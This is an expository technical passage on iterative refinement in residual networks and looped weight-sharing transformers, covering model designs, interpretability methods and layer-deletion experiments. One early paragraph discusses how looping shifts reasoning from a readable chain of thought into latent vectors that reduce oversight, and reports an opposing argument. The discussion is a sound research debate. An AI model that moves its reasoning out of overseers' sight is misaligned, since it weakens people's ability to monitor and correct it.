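# Iterative refinement in residual networks and what it predicts for looped, weight-sharing transformers

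## Residual streams, shared weights and looped language models

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, is a stack of layers. It represents each token (a word or fragment of a word) as a vector. The layers update these vectors in turn, and after the last layer the model predicts the next token. In a standard transformer, each layer has its own weights and adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it. A looped transformer stores fewer layers and runs some of them several times.

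Much evidence suggests that neighbouring layers of a standard transformer make successive corrections to the same estimate. If so, does a model that loops one block of layers do the same thing with fewer weights? And is it easier to understand, since it has fewer distinct parts to analyse?

The second question matters in practice because many current models write out their intermediate reasoning as a readable chain of thought, and looping moves some of that work into vectors that people cannot read. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) warns that this reduces both interpretability and control. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, a commentary on OpenAI's looped model GPT-6 Astra, sets out the opposing case that a loop is no worse for oversight than a standard transformer with as many layers as the loop executes, which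 a company could always have built. On that argument, a looped model should be compared with a model of unshared depth, which has the same number of layer executions but separate weights for each.

### The running state

Write h_0 for the vector that enters the first layer at some token position, and h_l for the vector after l layers. Layer l computes an update f_l from the current vector and adds it:

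h_(l+1) = h_l + f_l(h_l)

Interpretability researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Each token position has its own, and its width stays the same from the first layer to the last.

Each update has two parts. Attention gathers information from the current position and earlier ones, in proportions that it computes from the vectors themselves. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network, then transforms each position on its own, so attention is the only route by which information moves between tokens. In the standard arrangement, which *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) writes out, both parts read a normalised copy of the stream and leave the stream itself unnormalised. With n for the normalisation:

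a_l = Attention(n(h_l))

m_l = MLP(n(h_l + a_l))

f_l(h_l) = a_l + m_l

Substituting the update into itself, layer after layer, gives the state after L layers:

h_L = h_0 + f_0(h_0) + f_1(h_1) + … + f_(L−1)(h_(L−1))

The final state h_L is the input vector plus the outputs of all the layers. A layer can erase an earlier contribution only by adding its negative. The terms still depend on one another, because the input to f_5, for example, already contains the outputs of layers 0 to 4, so deleting one term changes all the later ones. After the last layer, a normalisation and an output matrix turn h_L into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

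Every layer reads from and writes to the same residual stream, so a block's output has the same format as its input. McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, give this as the reason a block of layers from an ordinary model can be looped. A shared format is a weaker property than refinement, because it holds whether successive layers correct one estimate or write unrelated facts into different directions of the vector. The term "refinement" also has several meanings.

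### Looping a block

Weight tying, or weight sharing, means using the same parameters at several points in depth. A looped model ties a group of layers, the shared block, and runs the group repeatedly. Let F stand for one complete pass through the block (one loop), let t count the loops, and let e be the encoded input:

h_(t+1) = F(h_t, e)

F has no index because every loop uses the same weights, whereas each f_l in a standard transformer has its own. Ignoring e, a looped model is therefore a special case of an unshared stack of the same depth, in which layers at matching positions in each cycle are constrained to have equal weights. The updates can still differ between loops, since F is nonlinear and its input changes from one loop to the next.

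In the models discussed here, the shared layers run in order and then repeat: 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 3, 4. Many designs also have unshared layers before and after the loop. Those before it, the prelude, run once and produce e. Those after it, the coda, run once and prepare the last state for the output matrix.

A looped model has a stored depth, the number of distinct layers, and an executed depth, which counts a layer each time it runs. Blayney and colleagues call each execution of a layer a "virtual layer", so 4 layers looped 16 times give 64 virtual layers. For p prelude layers, k shared layers, l coda layers and d loops, *LoopCD* (2026) gives the stored depth as p + k + l and the executed depth as p + kd + l. Two models can have the same stored and executed depths but arrange their layers differently. *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares two models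 that each store 28 layers and execute 112. One loops its whole stack four times (28 × 4 = 112). The other has 8 prelude layers, 12 shared layers looped eight times and 8 coda layers (8 + 12 × 8 + 8 = 112). Looping saves memory, but a virtual layer takes as much arithmetic as an ordinary layer of the same size.

The e in the looped update stands for input injection, the practice of feeding the encoded input into the block again at every loop. Without it the input enters only as the starting state, and later loops have access to whatever the stream still holds of it. Some designs add e to the state. Others join the two vectors end to end and use a learned matrix, an adapter, to bring the result back to the normal width. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, put both into one form:

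h_(t+1) = A h_t + B e + R(h_t, e)

R collects everything that the attention and MLP parts contribute during the loop. When the design simply adds e, A is the identity matrix and the old state passes through intact, as in a standard transformer. With an adapter, A is whatever matrix training produces. Unrolling T loops shows what that does to the running sum:

h_T = A^T h_0 + the sum over t from 0 to T−1 of A^(T−1−t) [B e + R(h_t, e)]

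The superscripts are powers, so A^T means A applied T times. A acts on loop t's contribution once for every later loop. If A shrinks vectors, early contributions fade, while e is supplied again in every loop. Some looped models settle into a state that further loops barely change, partly because of A.

### From the Universal Transformer to 2026

Dehghani and colleagues proposed the Universal Transformer in 2018, and *Looped World Models* (2026) credits it as the first looped transformer. It combined weight sharing across depth with Adaptive Computation Time, a rule that lets the number of loops depend on the input. Translation models with recurrently stacked layers followed, as did ALBERT (Lan and colleagues, 2019), a text encoder that shared weights to reduce model size. *Loop Dropout* (2026) places all of these models in one line of work on parameter sharing. Also in 2019, Bai, Kolter and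 Koltun introduced deep equilibrium models, which have no loop count and instead use a numerical solver to search directly for a fixed point, a state that one more application of the layer would leave unchanged.

Interest in reusing parameters then fell as models grew, according to *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It returned strongly in 2025, partly to save memory and partly because researchers had begun to treat extra loops as reasoning steps that need no written text. According to *Tying the Loop* (2026), Saunshi and colleagues framed the comparison that matters most here, between a k-layer model looped L times and a kL-layer model without shared weights.

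Companies have since adopted the design. Astral Codex Ten describes GPT-6 Astra as looped and reports Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that the depth of its computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In November 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai presented GLM-5.4, which runs 28 layers twice. The Russian press report *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* (ixbt.com, 2026) adds that Z.ai adapted it from GLM-5, an already trained model with 750 billion parameters, and had not yet published the new model's weights. Outside researchers need the weights to study a model's internal states, so the evidence on how looped models compute comes from much smaller open models.

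### Four looped designs

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained Huginn-0125 from scratch on 800 billion tokens. It has 3.5 billion parameters in two prelude layers, four shared layers and two coda layers. The looped state starts as random noise, and an adapter merges it with the prelude's output at the start of every loop. So that the model would work at many depths, the researchers drew the number of loops during training at random from a distribution with a mean of 32, in which most draws fall below the mean and a few lie far above it. To save memory, they backpropagated through only the last eight loops. At 32 loops Huginn executes 132 virtual layers, and training it took roughly as much computation as training a standard transformer with 32 billion parameters.

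Ouro, from Zhu and colleagues, has no prelude, coda or input injection. The token embeddings are the starting state, and the whole stack runs four times. The 1.4-billion-parameter version has 24 layers, and the team made the 48-layer, 2.6-billion-parameter version by duplicating those layers partway through training and then continuing to train.

Ouro also differs in what its training rewards. Under deep supervision, the state at the end of every loop goes through the output matrix and has to predict the next token, where Huginn's training scores only the state after the final loop of each run. A small exit gate reads each end-of-loop state and outputs a probability λ_t of stopping there, given that the model has not stopped already. The probability of stopping at loop 1 is then p_1 = λ_1, at loop 2 it is p_2 = (1 − λ_1) λ_2, and so on, with the remainder going to loop 4. If ℓ_t is the prediction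 loss after loop t, the training loss for one token is

p_1 ℓ_1 + p_2 ℓ_2 + p_3 ℓ_3 + p_4 ℓ_4 − β H(p)

H(p) is the entropy of the stopping probabilities, which is larger when they are more evenly spread, and β sets its weight. Zhu and colleagues included the entropy term because later loops usually predict better at first, so the gate gives them more probability, and they then receive still more training. Without the term, the gate would learn to always choose the last loop. A further training stage freezes the language model and tunes only the gate. In use, the model can stop at the first loop where the accumulated stopping probability passes a chosen threshold.

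McLeish and colleagues made their retrofitted models from ordinary trained transformers. They used early layers as the prelude and later layers as the shared block and coda, and discarded the layers in between. From TinyLlama's 22 layers, numbered from zero, they kept layers 0–3 as the prelude, 10–17 as the shared block and 18–21 as the coda. They then added an adapter for input injection, as in Huginn, and continued training while increasing the average number of loops. Retrofitted Llama, made from Llama-3.2-1B, has four prelude, six shared and four coda layers. Its shared layers had already learned separate roles in an unshared stack, so it is a useful intermediate case between ordinary and looped transformers.

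Parcae loops the middle third of its layers. Prairie and colleagues restrict A to a diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1 to stop the state from growing without limit over many loops. Each coordinate of the old state shrinks by its own learned factor at every loop before the model adds the new contributions. They also normalise e and draw a separate loop count for each sequence in a training batch.

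The table draws on Blayney and colleagues' comparison of designs. Its virtual layer counts are based on the stated number of loops, or on the mean where the number varies.

| Model | Prelude / shared / coda layers | Loops in training | Virtual layers | Starting state | Input injection | Loss applies to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-0125 | 2 / 4 / 2 | random, mean 32 | 132 | noise | yes | last loop |
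| Ouro 1.4B | 0 / 24 / 0 | 4 | 96 | token embeddings | no | every loop |
| Ouro 2.6B | 0 / 48 / 0 | 4 | 192 | token embeddings | no | every loop |
| Retrofitted Llama | 4 / 6 / 4 | random, mean 32 | 200 | noise | yes | last loop |
| Parcae 770M | 6 / 6 / 6 | random, mean 8 | 60 | noise | yes | last loop |

The models also differ in where they normalise, which affects the algebra above. Retrofitted Llama and Parcae normalise only the inputs to the attention and MLP layers. Huginn normalises the stream itself after every attention and MLP step, and Ouro does so at the end of each loop, so their final states are sums of contributions only up to repeated rescaling.

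### Three ways to read an intermediate state

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies a model's final normalisation and output matrix to an intermediate state h_l to show which tokens score highest. This needs no training, but it assumes that the intermediate state uses the same coordinates as the final one. The assumption is safest for Ouro at the end of a loop, because deep supervision trains that state to be decodable. In a model with a coda, the lens skips layers that would normally process the state first, so an unreadable result may mean that the state is in a different format, not that the answer is missing. For Parcae, which has an extra linear map between the loop and the coda, Blayney and colleagues apply that map before the lens.

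A linear probe is a small classifier trained on a model's stored states while the model's weights stay frozen. It computes a weighted sum of the state's coordinates for each possible label. Blayney and colleagues, for example, train a separate probe at every virtual layer. They average the state over all tokens of a question and one candidate answer, map the average to a single score, and choose the candidate with the highest score. Because a probe learns its own directions, it can find information that the logit lens misses. Its success shows that the information is present in a simple form, but not whether the model uses it.

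Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, say "The capital of France is", and stores an activation from a chosen layer and position. The researcher then runs the model on "The capital of Italy is", replaces the activation at the same layer and position with the stored one, and lets the computation continue. If the prediction shifts from Rome towards Paris, the output depends on information in the replaced activation. In a looped model, the researcher can also choose which loop to patch. Patching can change a layer's output in the third loop without changing its output in the first two, whereas editing the layer's weights affects every loop.

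## What it means for a network to refine iteratively

The idea that layers refine an estimate comes from research on image classifiers. In a residual network for images (ResNet), the counterpart of a transformer layer is a residual block, a few convolutional layers that together add one update to the state. The blocks form stages. The state keeps its dimensions within a stage, and a projection between stages typically lowers the image resolution and adds channels. Researchers have used "iterative refinement" for three different claims about these blocks:

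- Same-quantity estimation: successive blocks estimate the same features, with falling error.
- Loss descent: each block moves the state in a direction that lowers the loss.
- Convergence: the updates shrink towards zero, and the state settles at a value that further updates would leave in place.

### Same-quantity estimation

*Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) proposes that the first block of each stage in a residual network makes a rough estimate of that stage's features, and the remaining blocks improve it. On this view, a new level of abstraction begins only with a new stage. In the traditional account of deep learning, every layer computes a new level from the one below, going from edges to shapes to objects.

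Let a_k be the value of one feature after block k, and let A be the value that the stage is estimating. Both depend on the input image. Greff and colleagues require every estimate to be unbiased, meaning that its error averages to zero over the inputs:

E[a_k − A] = 0 for every block k in the stage

Subtracting the condition for block k − 1 from the condition for block k removes A:

E[a_k − a_(k−1)] = 0

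In a residual network, a_k = a_(k−1) + f_k, so E[f_k] = 0. A block can raise a feature on one image and lower it on another, but its updates must average to zero.

Zero-mean updates are weak evidence of refinement on their own. They keep the average error constant from block to block, so the estimates are all unbiased only if one of them is. A block could also replace a feature with an unrelated one that has the same average. Refinement therefore also requires the spread of the errors to fall.

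Greff and colleagues show how a network could achieve that in their analysis of highway networks, an older design in which a learned gate T mixes the previous estimate with a new one, H_k:

a_k = (1 − T) a_(k−1) + T H_k

If the two estimates have independent errors with variances v_old and v_new, the mixture has the smallest error when T = v_old / (v_old + v_new). If each new estimate has the same variance as the first, the best values of T are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which makes a_k the plain average of all the estimates so far.

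To test the idea, the researchers ran 5,000 validation images through a 50-layer ResNet and recorded the state after every block. In the first three stages the error averaged close to zero, and its standard deviation fell from block to block. The fourth stage, which has three blocks, underestimated its features. Because A cannot be observed, the test uses the stage's own final output in its place. This makes the falling standard deviation less informative, because it would fall even if the blocks added independent random numbers, since fewer would remain to be added after each block.

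A visualisation by Chu and colleagues, which Greff and colleagues reproduce, shows how a network can refine one feature. It follows one filter through the three blocks of a ResNet's first stage. After the first block, the nine image patches that activated the filter most were three light sources and six specular highlights (bright reflections on shiny surfaces). In later blocks, eight of the nine were highlights, so the filter had become more selective while still responding to roughly the same thing.

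### Loss descent

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, defined refinement by its effect on the loss. Write ℒ(h) for the loss that the final classifier would incur if it read the state h directly, and g_l for the gradient of ℒ at h_l. A first-order Taylor expansion gives the effect of one block:

ℒ(h_l + f_l(h_l)) ≈ ℒ(h_l) + f_l(h_l) · g_l

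The same expansion at every block from i to the last gives

ℒ(h_L) ≈ ℒ(h_i) + the sum over l from i to L−1 of f_l(h_l) · g_l

Training lowers the left side. It can do this by making the dot products negative, so that each block moves the state against the gradient. A block then acts like a step of gradient descent that changes the state instead of the weights. The derivation shows that blocks tend to do this, not that they must, because only the sum has to be negative, and one block could raise the loss if others made up for it.

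The approximation also requires small updates, because the terms it leaves out grow with the square of the update. For example, if ℒ(h) = h²/2 and h = 1, the gradient is 1. An update of −0.5 lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.125, but an update of −3, in the same direction, raises it to 2.

Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the cosine between each block's update and the gradient in four networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The cosine was negative for every block, most clearly for the later ones. The later blocks also changed the state by a smaller fraction of its length, so the first-order approximation is most accurate for them.

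The early blocks behaved differently in two of the networks, which had no convolutional layers between stages. Their first block's update was up to twice as long as the state it was added to, and removing that block destroyed the network's accuracy. Removing most of the later blocks had little effect. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that early blocks build representations and later blocks refine them. This division was much weaker in the standard 110-layer ResNet and a wide ResNet, where convolutional layers between the stages make the large changes, so most residual blocks can refine.

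In the last blocks of the 110-layer network, the cosine between the update and the loss gradient was only about −0.1. This is still far from what chance would produce, because the state there contains 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 numbers, and the cosine between random directions in that many dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.016. But the square of −0.1 is 0.01, so only about 1% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient. The other 99% has no first-order effect on the loss for that image, so loss descent leaves most of what these blocks write unexplained.

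The researchers also looked at which images benefit, defining borderline images as those where a change of less than 10% in probability would flip the prediction to or from the correct class. Each of the last five blocks corrected a substantial share of the borderline images that the previous block had left wrong, while the loss on images that were already correct got worse.

Finally, they applied the last block 20 more times than in training. The activations exploded until the researchers scaled down the block's output. With that correction, accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, but there were only about 51 such images, and the loss on the test set as a whole increased. (When they instead trained networks with shared blocks, simple sharing performed badly.)

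### Convergence

Lower loss after a few extra steps does not show that a state has settled. Lippl, Peters and Kriegeskorte tested for settling directly in *Can neural networks benefit from objectives that encourage iterative convergent computations?* They trained six copies of a ResNet on CIFAR-10, each with three stages of 16 blocks. When they skipped from each block straight to the next stage, classification error fell smoothly as more blocks ran. Repeating the last block of each stage up to 16 more times lowered accuracy in all three stages, though least in the first.

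Lippl and colleagues compare this to travelling towards an estimate at constant speed and overshooting it. The network approaches its answer because training fixes the number of steps, but nothing in training rewards staying there. A toy network with the same weights in every block also overshot. Classification got worse when the researchers forced convergence by limiting how much a block's update can differ between two nearby states. They take this as a sign that the ordinary networks' accuracy depends partly on not converging.

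### Why no claim implies another

Three small numerical cases separate the claims.

Loss descent can occur without the other two. Suppose a classifier's margin for the correct class is the sum of three features, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)). Each of three layers changes a different feature from 0 to 1. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31, then 0.13, then 0.05, and every update has a cosine of −0.58 with the gradient. But every update has length 1, so the updates do not shrink, and no layer improves a feature that another layer has estimated.

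A state can also converge to the wrong value. Suppose the correct value is −1 on every input, and the state moves through 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 towards 1. The updates halve each time, but the squared error grows from 1 to 2.25, 3.06 and 3.52. These values are biased even as estimates of the state's own limit, 1, because they are all too low.

A network can satisfy same-quantity estimation alone. Suppose a feature's true value is 0 for two inputs. On the first input, successive layers estimate it as 10, −9, 8.5 and −8.25, and the size of the estimates continues to fall toward 8. On the second, they give the same numbers with opposite signs. The estimates are unbiased and their spread always falls, but the state still changes by at least 16 from one layer to the next. If the classifier gives this feature no weight, the updates do not lower the loss either.

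All three claims can also be true at once. With a squared-error loss, a layer that halves the distance to the correct value satisfies all three, provided that the starting errors average to zero. "Refinement" usually suggests this combination, but each claim needs to be measured separately.

### The ensemble reading

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, offered another explanation of how residual networks use depth. An ensemble is a set of models whose outputs are combined, usually by averaging. Two residual blocks compute

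h_2 = h_0 + f_0(h_0) + f_1(h_0 + f_0(h_0))

Veit and colleagues treat a residual network as a collection of paths. At each block, a path either goes through the block's function f or takes the skip connection, so n blocks give 2^n paths. Deleting a block leaves half of them.

They tested the idea on a trained 110-layer ResNet with 54 blocks. Removing any single block barely changed its accuracy on CIFAR-10, except for blocks where the image resolution drops. In VGG, a network without skip connections, removing any one layer reduced accuracy to chance. Removing more blocks from the ResNet raised the error smoothly. With ten blocks removed, 2^44 paths remained and the error was around 20%, compared with about 6% for the intact network. They then swapped random pairs of blocks with compatible dimensions and measured the disorder with Kendall's tau, a statistic that compares two orderings. Error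 again rose smoothly with disorder.

They also found that nearly all the gradient during training arrives through short paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. More than 95% of paths pass through 19 to 35 blocks. To favour short paths, they retrained the network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each batch. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the fully trained network, a difference that was not statistically significant.

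NIPS 2016 published its reviews of the paper, and several of the objections still apply. One reviewer pointed out that the expansion into 2^n paths is exact only if the blocks are linear. For a nonlinear block, f_1(h_0 + f_0(h_0)) does not split into separate contributions from h_0 and f_0(h_0). Another noted that the paper never defines an ensemble. A third suggested, as a simpler explanation, that the network is robust because each block's output is small compared with the sum of all the blocks' outputs.

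Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, supply an expansion that also works for nonlinear blocks. If a factor λ scales every block's output, the state after n blocks is

h_n = h_0 + λ × the sum over i of f_i(h_0) + λ² × the sum over pairs i < j of f_j′(h_0) f_i(h_0) + higher-order terms

Here f_j′ is the matrix of derivatives of f_j. The first sum is an ensemble in the ordinary sense, since the network applies every block to the same starting state and adds the results. Reordering the blocks doesn't change this sum. Order first matters in the λ² term, where block j responds to block i's output.

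With λ = 1/n, deleting one block changes the first-order sum by roughly 1/n, and swapping two neighbours changes one second-order term, of size about 1/n². Both operations therefore have little effect on any network with many small updates, whatever its blocks compute. But there are about n²/2 pairs, so together the second-order terms can matter even though each is tiny.

### Evidence that separates the two readings

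The deletion and reordering results fit both the ensemble account and the iterative refinement account. In the ensemble account, damage removes some paths and leaves the others. Greff and colleagues argue that blocks in a stage all read and write estimates of the same features, so a missing block lowers the quality of the next block's input without changing its meaning. Their account also explains how a block can still work when its input has changed, which the ensemble account does not explain.

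Negative cosines between layers' updates and the gradient do not distinguish iterative refinement from an ensemble either. The three layers in the loss-descent example above form an ensemble, because they detect unrelated features and each adds independent support for the right class, yet all their updates have negative cosines with the gradient.

A puzzle raised in the NIPS reviews slightly favours the view that successive blocks estimate the same quantity. If a block added the same constant vector to the state for every image, later blocks would adapt to it during training, and deleting the block would shift all their inputs. Deletion has only a mild effect, which suggests that blocks add little constant drift, as the condition E[f_k] = 0 requires. Path counting gives no reason to expect so little drift, though batch normalisation, which rescales activations inside these blocks, might produce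 it. Jastrzębski and colleagues also found that the first blocks are indispensable, which counts against the view that the network is an ensemble of interchangeable members. This finding is compatible with refinement, because something has to make the first estimate.

The most direct difference between iterative refinement and an ensemble is that refining blocks must use earlier blocks' estimates, while ensemble members need not. A block that corrects an error has to respond to it, which puts the block's effect in the second-order and higher terms of Dherin and Munn's expansion.

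Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, looked for a difference in how loss falls with depth. They compared averaging with a stricter form of refinement, in which layers take small steps along a smooth path:

- On a smooth path, each of L layers makes an error of about 1/L². If the errors are independent, they add up to √L × 1/L² = L^(−3/2). Near its minimum the loss grows with the square of the error, so it falls as 1/L³.
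- Under averaging, each layer contributes an independent error of about 1/L. The total is √L × 1/L = L^(−1/2), and the loss falls as 1/L.

Neighbouring updates should also point in similar directions on a smooth path, and be nearly perpendicular under averaging. Liu and colleagues checked these predictions by training small residual networks to imitate deeper ones. When the deeper network's layers all had the same weights, which makes its path smooth, the exponent approached 3. With independent weights it stayed near 1. Networks that imitated the smooth path also gave an exponent near 1 before training had finished, so the exponent alone is not enough to tell a smooth path from averaging.

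For language models, they fitted about 200 published results from the Chinchilla scaling study and found an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3. In the language model Pythia-410m, neighbouring updates were only weakly correlated. They conclude that most layers reduce error by averaging, but acknowledge that another mechanism could produce the same statistics.

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, show what averaging can and cannot remove. Let V be the average squared error of L layers' separate predictions, and C the average product of the errors of two different layers. The squared error of their mean is then

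C + (V − C)/L

Only the second part falls with depth. One NIPS reviewer had asked whether a ResNet might be an "echo chamber" in which every member votes the same way. In that case V = C, and extra layers bring no benefit. In small attention models trained to find and average two matching items, Peng and colleagues found that both C and V − C approached constants, so the loss fell as 1/L towards a floor. Their models were ensembles by design, because every layer read the same unchanging context.

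Layers can average their estimates and still be estimating the same quantity. The earlier highway example was a running average of independent estimates, and its error falls with every layer. The evidence from Liu and colleagues is therefore evidence against a smooth path, but it does not settle whether neighbouring layers estimate the same thing. It is also compatible with specialisation. Liu and colleagues suggest that layers may form groups with different functions, with averaging inside each group.

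## Deleting and swapping layers in standard transformers

Veit and colleagues' deletion test gives a similar result on language models. Belrose and colleagues ran it in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) and found that only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Researchers have since also swapped, shuffled and repeated layers, which gives more evidence on whether neighbouring layers do the same work.

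### Deleting or swapping a single layer

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested four GPT-2 models with 12 to 48 layers and four Pythia models with 24 or 32. An expanded version, with Jin Hwa Lee as a further author, appeared at NeurIPS 2025 as *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. The researchers did not retrain the models. They ran each one on a million tokens from the Pile, a large text collection, and deleted one layer or swapped two neighbours at a time. If h is the state that enters layer l, the computations to compare are

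normal: h + f_l(h) + f_(l+1)(h + f_l(h))

swap: h + f_(l+1)(h) + f_l(h + f_(l+1)(h))

deletion: h + f_(l+1)(h)

The swap and the deletion differ only in the swap's last term. If the swap does less damage, layer l still contributes something useful when it runs one place late.

Lad and colleagues measured how often a model's top-ranked next token stayed the same, how much the entropy of its prediction changed, and how far the new probabilities were from the original ones, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions. Swapping two neighbouring middle layers did less damage than deleting one.

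Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic. The models spread their probability over a great many tokens rather than always predicting the same one. Swapping the last two layers had the same effect on Pythia, while GPT-2 largely kept its predictions. Lad and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 is more tolerant partly because its developers trained it with dropout, which randomly switches off activations and so encourages redundancy. GPT-2's layers are also smaller. At about 1.5 billion parameters, GPT-2 has 48 layers and Pythia has 24, so deleting one layer removes roughly half as much of GPT-2.

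Deleting a single layer still changes 5–28% of the top predictions, so the models are less robust to deletion than these results may suggest. If deletions acted independently, removing eight layers would leave 7–66% of the predictions unchanged.

### Four stages of inference

Lad and colleagues propose that the uneven damage reflects four stages of processing. They looked for signs of each stage in 16 models, including the original eight and models from the Phi, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 families.

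In detokenization, which comes first, the model combines the vectors of the tokens in a long word or a person's full name, which often takes several tokens. Attention heads in the early layers give more of their attention to the previous five tokens than later heads do, and attention outputs there are large compared with MLP outputs.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to locate this process in Llama2-7B, where it takes two steps within layer 1. They found the same two steps in twelve models from eight families. The steps take 1 to 5 layers in models with rotary position embeddings, which encode position by rotating the vectors that attention compares, and 5 to 10 layers in models that learn a separate vector for each position.

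GPT-2 learns its position vectors. If it follows this pattern, removing most of its detokenizing layers individually does little harm, so the catastrophic damage from removing the first layer isn't typical of the whole stage. Lad and colleagues treat the first layer as an extension of the token embedding. Without that layer, every later layer receives inputs unlike those it was trained on.

The next stage is feature engineering, in which the model builds up information about meaning and context. One sign of this is how well a linear probe can tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (the Word-in-Context test). The probe's accuracy rises gradually, peaks around the middle layers and then declines. During this stage, the logit lens shows little progress towards predicting the next token. Lad and colleagues describe the stage as iterative refinement of features.

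Around halfway through the network, prediction ensembling begins. MLPs contribute more, and the logit lens output starts to approach the final prediction. Prediction neurons, which are MLP neurons that strongly raise the scores of a small set of tokens, such as those ending in "-ing", also become more numerous. Suppression neurons lower the scores of such a set. To find these neurons, Lad and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output weights by the model's output matrix, which gives the neuron's direct effect on every token's score. They suggest that the model combines the outputs of many prediction neurons to predict the next token, so deleting one layer removes only some of those outputs.

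The last few layers perform residual sharpening, which the NeurIPS version calls residual calibration. In these layers, suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons, MLP outputs are at their largest, and the entropy of the prediction falls. To test this account, the researchers took blocks of five neighbouring layers and ran each layer twice before moving to the next. Repeating blocks in the second half of the network lowered the final entropy. Lower entropy only shows that the model became more confident, but Qwen models also scored higher on benchmarks when the repeated block was at 80–90% of the depth.

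The boundaries are approximate, and Lad and colleagues warn that several stages can occur in one layer. The signatures are also averages over many tokens, and individual tokens may follow a different pattern.

### Mixing, compression and refinement

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) divides the network into three phases instead. In roughly the first 20% of the layers, attention is diffuse and mixes information between tokens. Between 20% and 85% of the depth, mixing largely stops and the states become compressed. In the last 15%, attention becomes highly localised and the model refines its prediction for each token.

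They attribute the middle phase to massive activations, which are extremely large values in the vectors of a few tokens, usually including the marker that opens the text. In the six models they compared layer by layer, the marker's vector suddenly grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, typically within the first few layers. At the same depth, many attention heads began to direct most of their attention to the marker, making it what researchers call an attention sink. Because a sink passes on almost no information, a head that attends to it adds little to the residual stream.

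A short calculation shows why one huge vector produces compression. Put the states of all tokens at one layer into a matrix X, with one row per token. Let M be the squared length of the opening marker's row, x_0, and R the sum of the squared lengths of the other rows. Let α, between 0 and 1, measure how closely the other rows align with x_0. The largest singular value of X, written σ_1, measures how much of the matrix lies along its strongest direction, and it satisfies

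σ_1² ≥ M + αR

This follows because σ_1² is the largest squared length of Xv over all vectors v of length 1, and choosing v along x_0 gives M + αR. The total squared length of the matrix is M + R, so if M is 100 times R, at least 99% of the total lies in one direction, even when α is zero.

To test the causal claim, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first-layer MLP's contribution to the opening marker in LLaMA3 8B. The marker's vector then stayed close to normal size, and the attention sinks disappeared. The entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few directions dominate, stayed at 0.4–0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02.

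The bound holds even when the other rows have nothing in common with x_0, so the low entropy can come almost entirely from one token. In these models M did dominate αR throughout the phase, so low entropy alone does not show that the model compressed the states of the other tokens. The researchers' probes provide separate evidence that the middle layers are distinctive. Linear probes for classification worked best at 25–75% of the depth, whereas answers decoded with the logit lens generally improved little before 40–60%.

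That improvement begins inside the compression phase, near Lad and colleagues' boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues don't count this point as a boundary because the massive activations neither appear nor disappear there, so the number of stages depends partly on the measurement. On their account, many attention heads in a middle layer may contribute very little, which could be one reason why deleting the layer can be harmless.

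### Rearranging the middle layers

Changing many layers at once is a harder test than deleting one. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) mainly used Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, and BERT-Large, an older text encoder with 24. They left the first and last few layers in place and altered a growing number of those between. For Llama2, they rescaled each benchmark so that 0 was the score from guessing and 1 was the intact model's score, then took the median across benchmarks. They did not retrain Llama2, but BERT's standard evaluation includes some fine-tuning, so BERT could adapt to the changes.

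They tried six arrangements of the middle layers:

- skipping them
- running them in reverse order
- running them in random order
- running them in parallel, so that each layer reads the same state and the model averages their outputs
- running the parallel group three times, feeding the average back in
- replacing every one of them with a copy of the centre layer, which is layer 16 in Llama2-7B and layer 12 in BERT

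Of these tests, the last arrangement is the closest to weight tying in a standard model. It did worst by far, with scores falling quickly to chance as more layers were replaced. Omitting the middle layers was much less harmful. The other arrangements degraded gradually, with the looped parallel group doing best, followed by random order, reverse order and a single parallel pass.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers share a representation space but perform different functions in it. The ranking supports this, because shuffled layers still do better than missing ones. But replacing layers with copies of layer 16 both removes what the other layers do and adds layer 16's update many times. In a follow-up analysis, the states drifted steadily away from each other during the repetitions, and their variance grew sharply in the last two layers. Repeated addition could cause this drift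 even if neighbouring layers had similar functions.

The looped parallel group helps to separate the two effects, because it reuses weights while keeping the functions of all the middle layers. If M layers run in parallel from state h, one pass gives

h + (f_1(h) + f_2(h) + … + f_M(h)) / M

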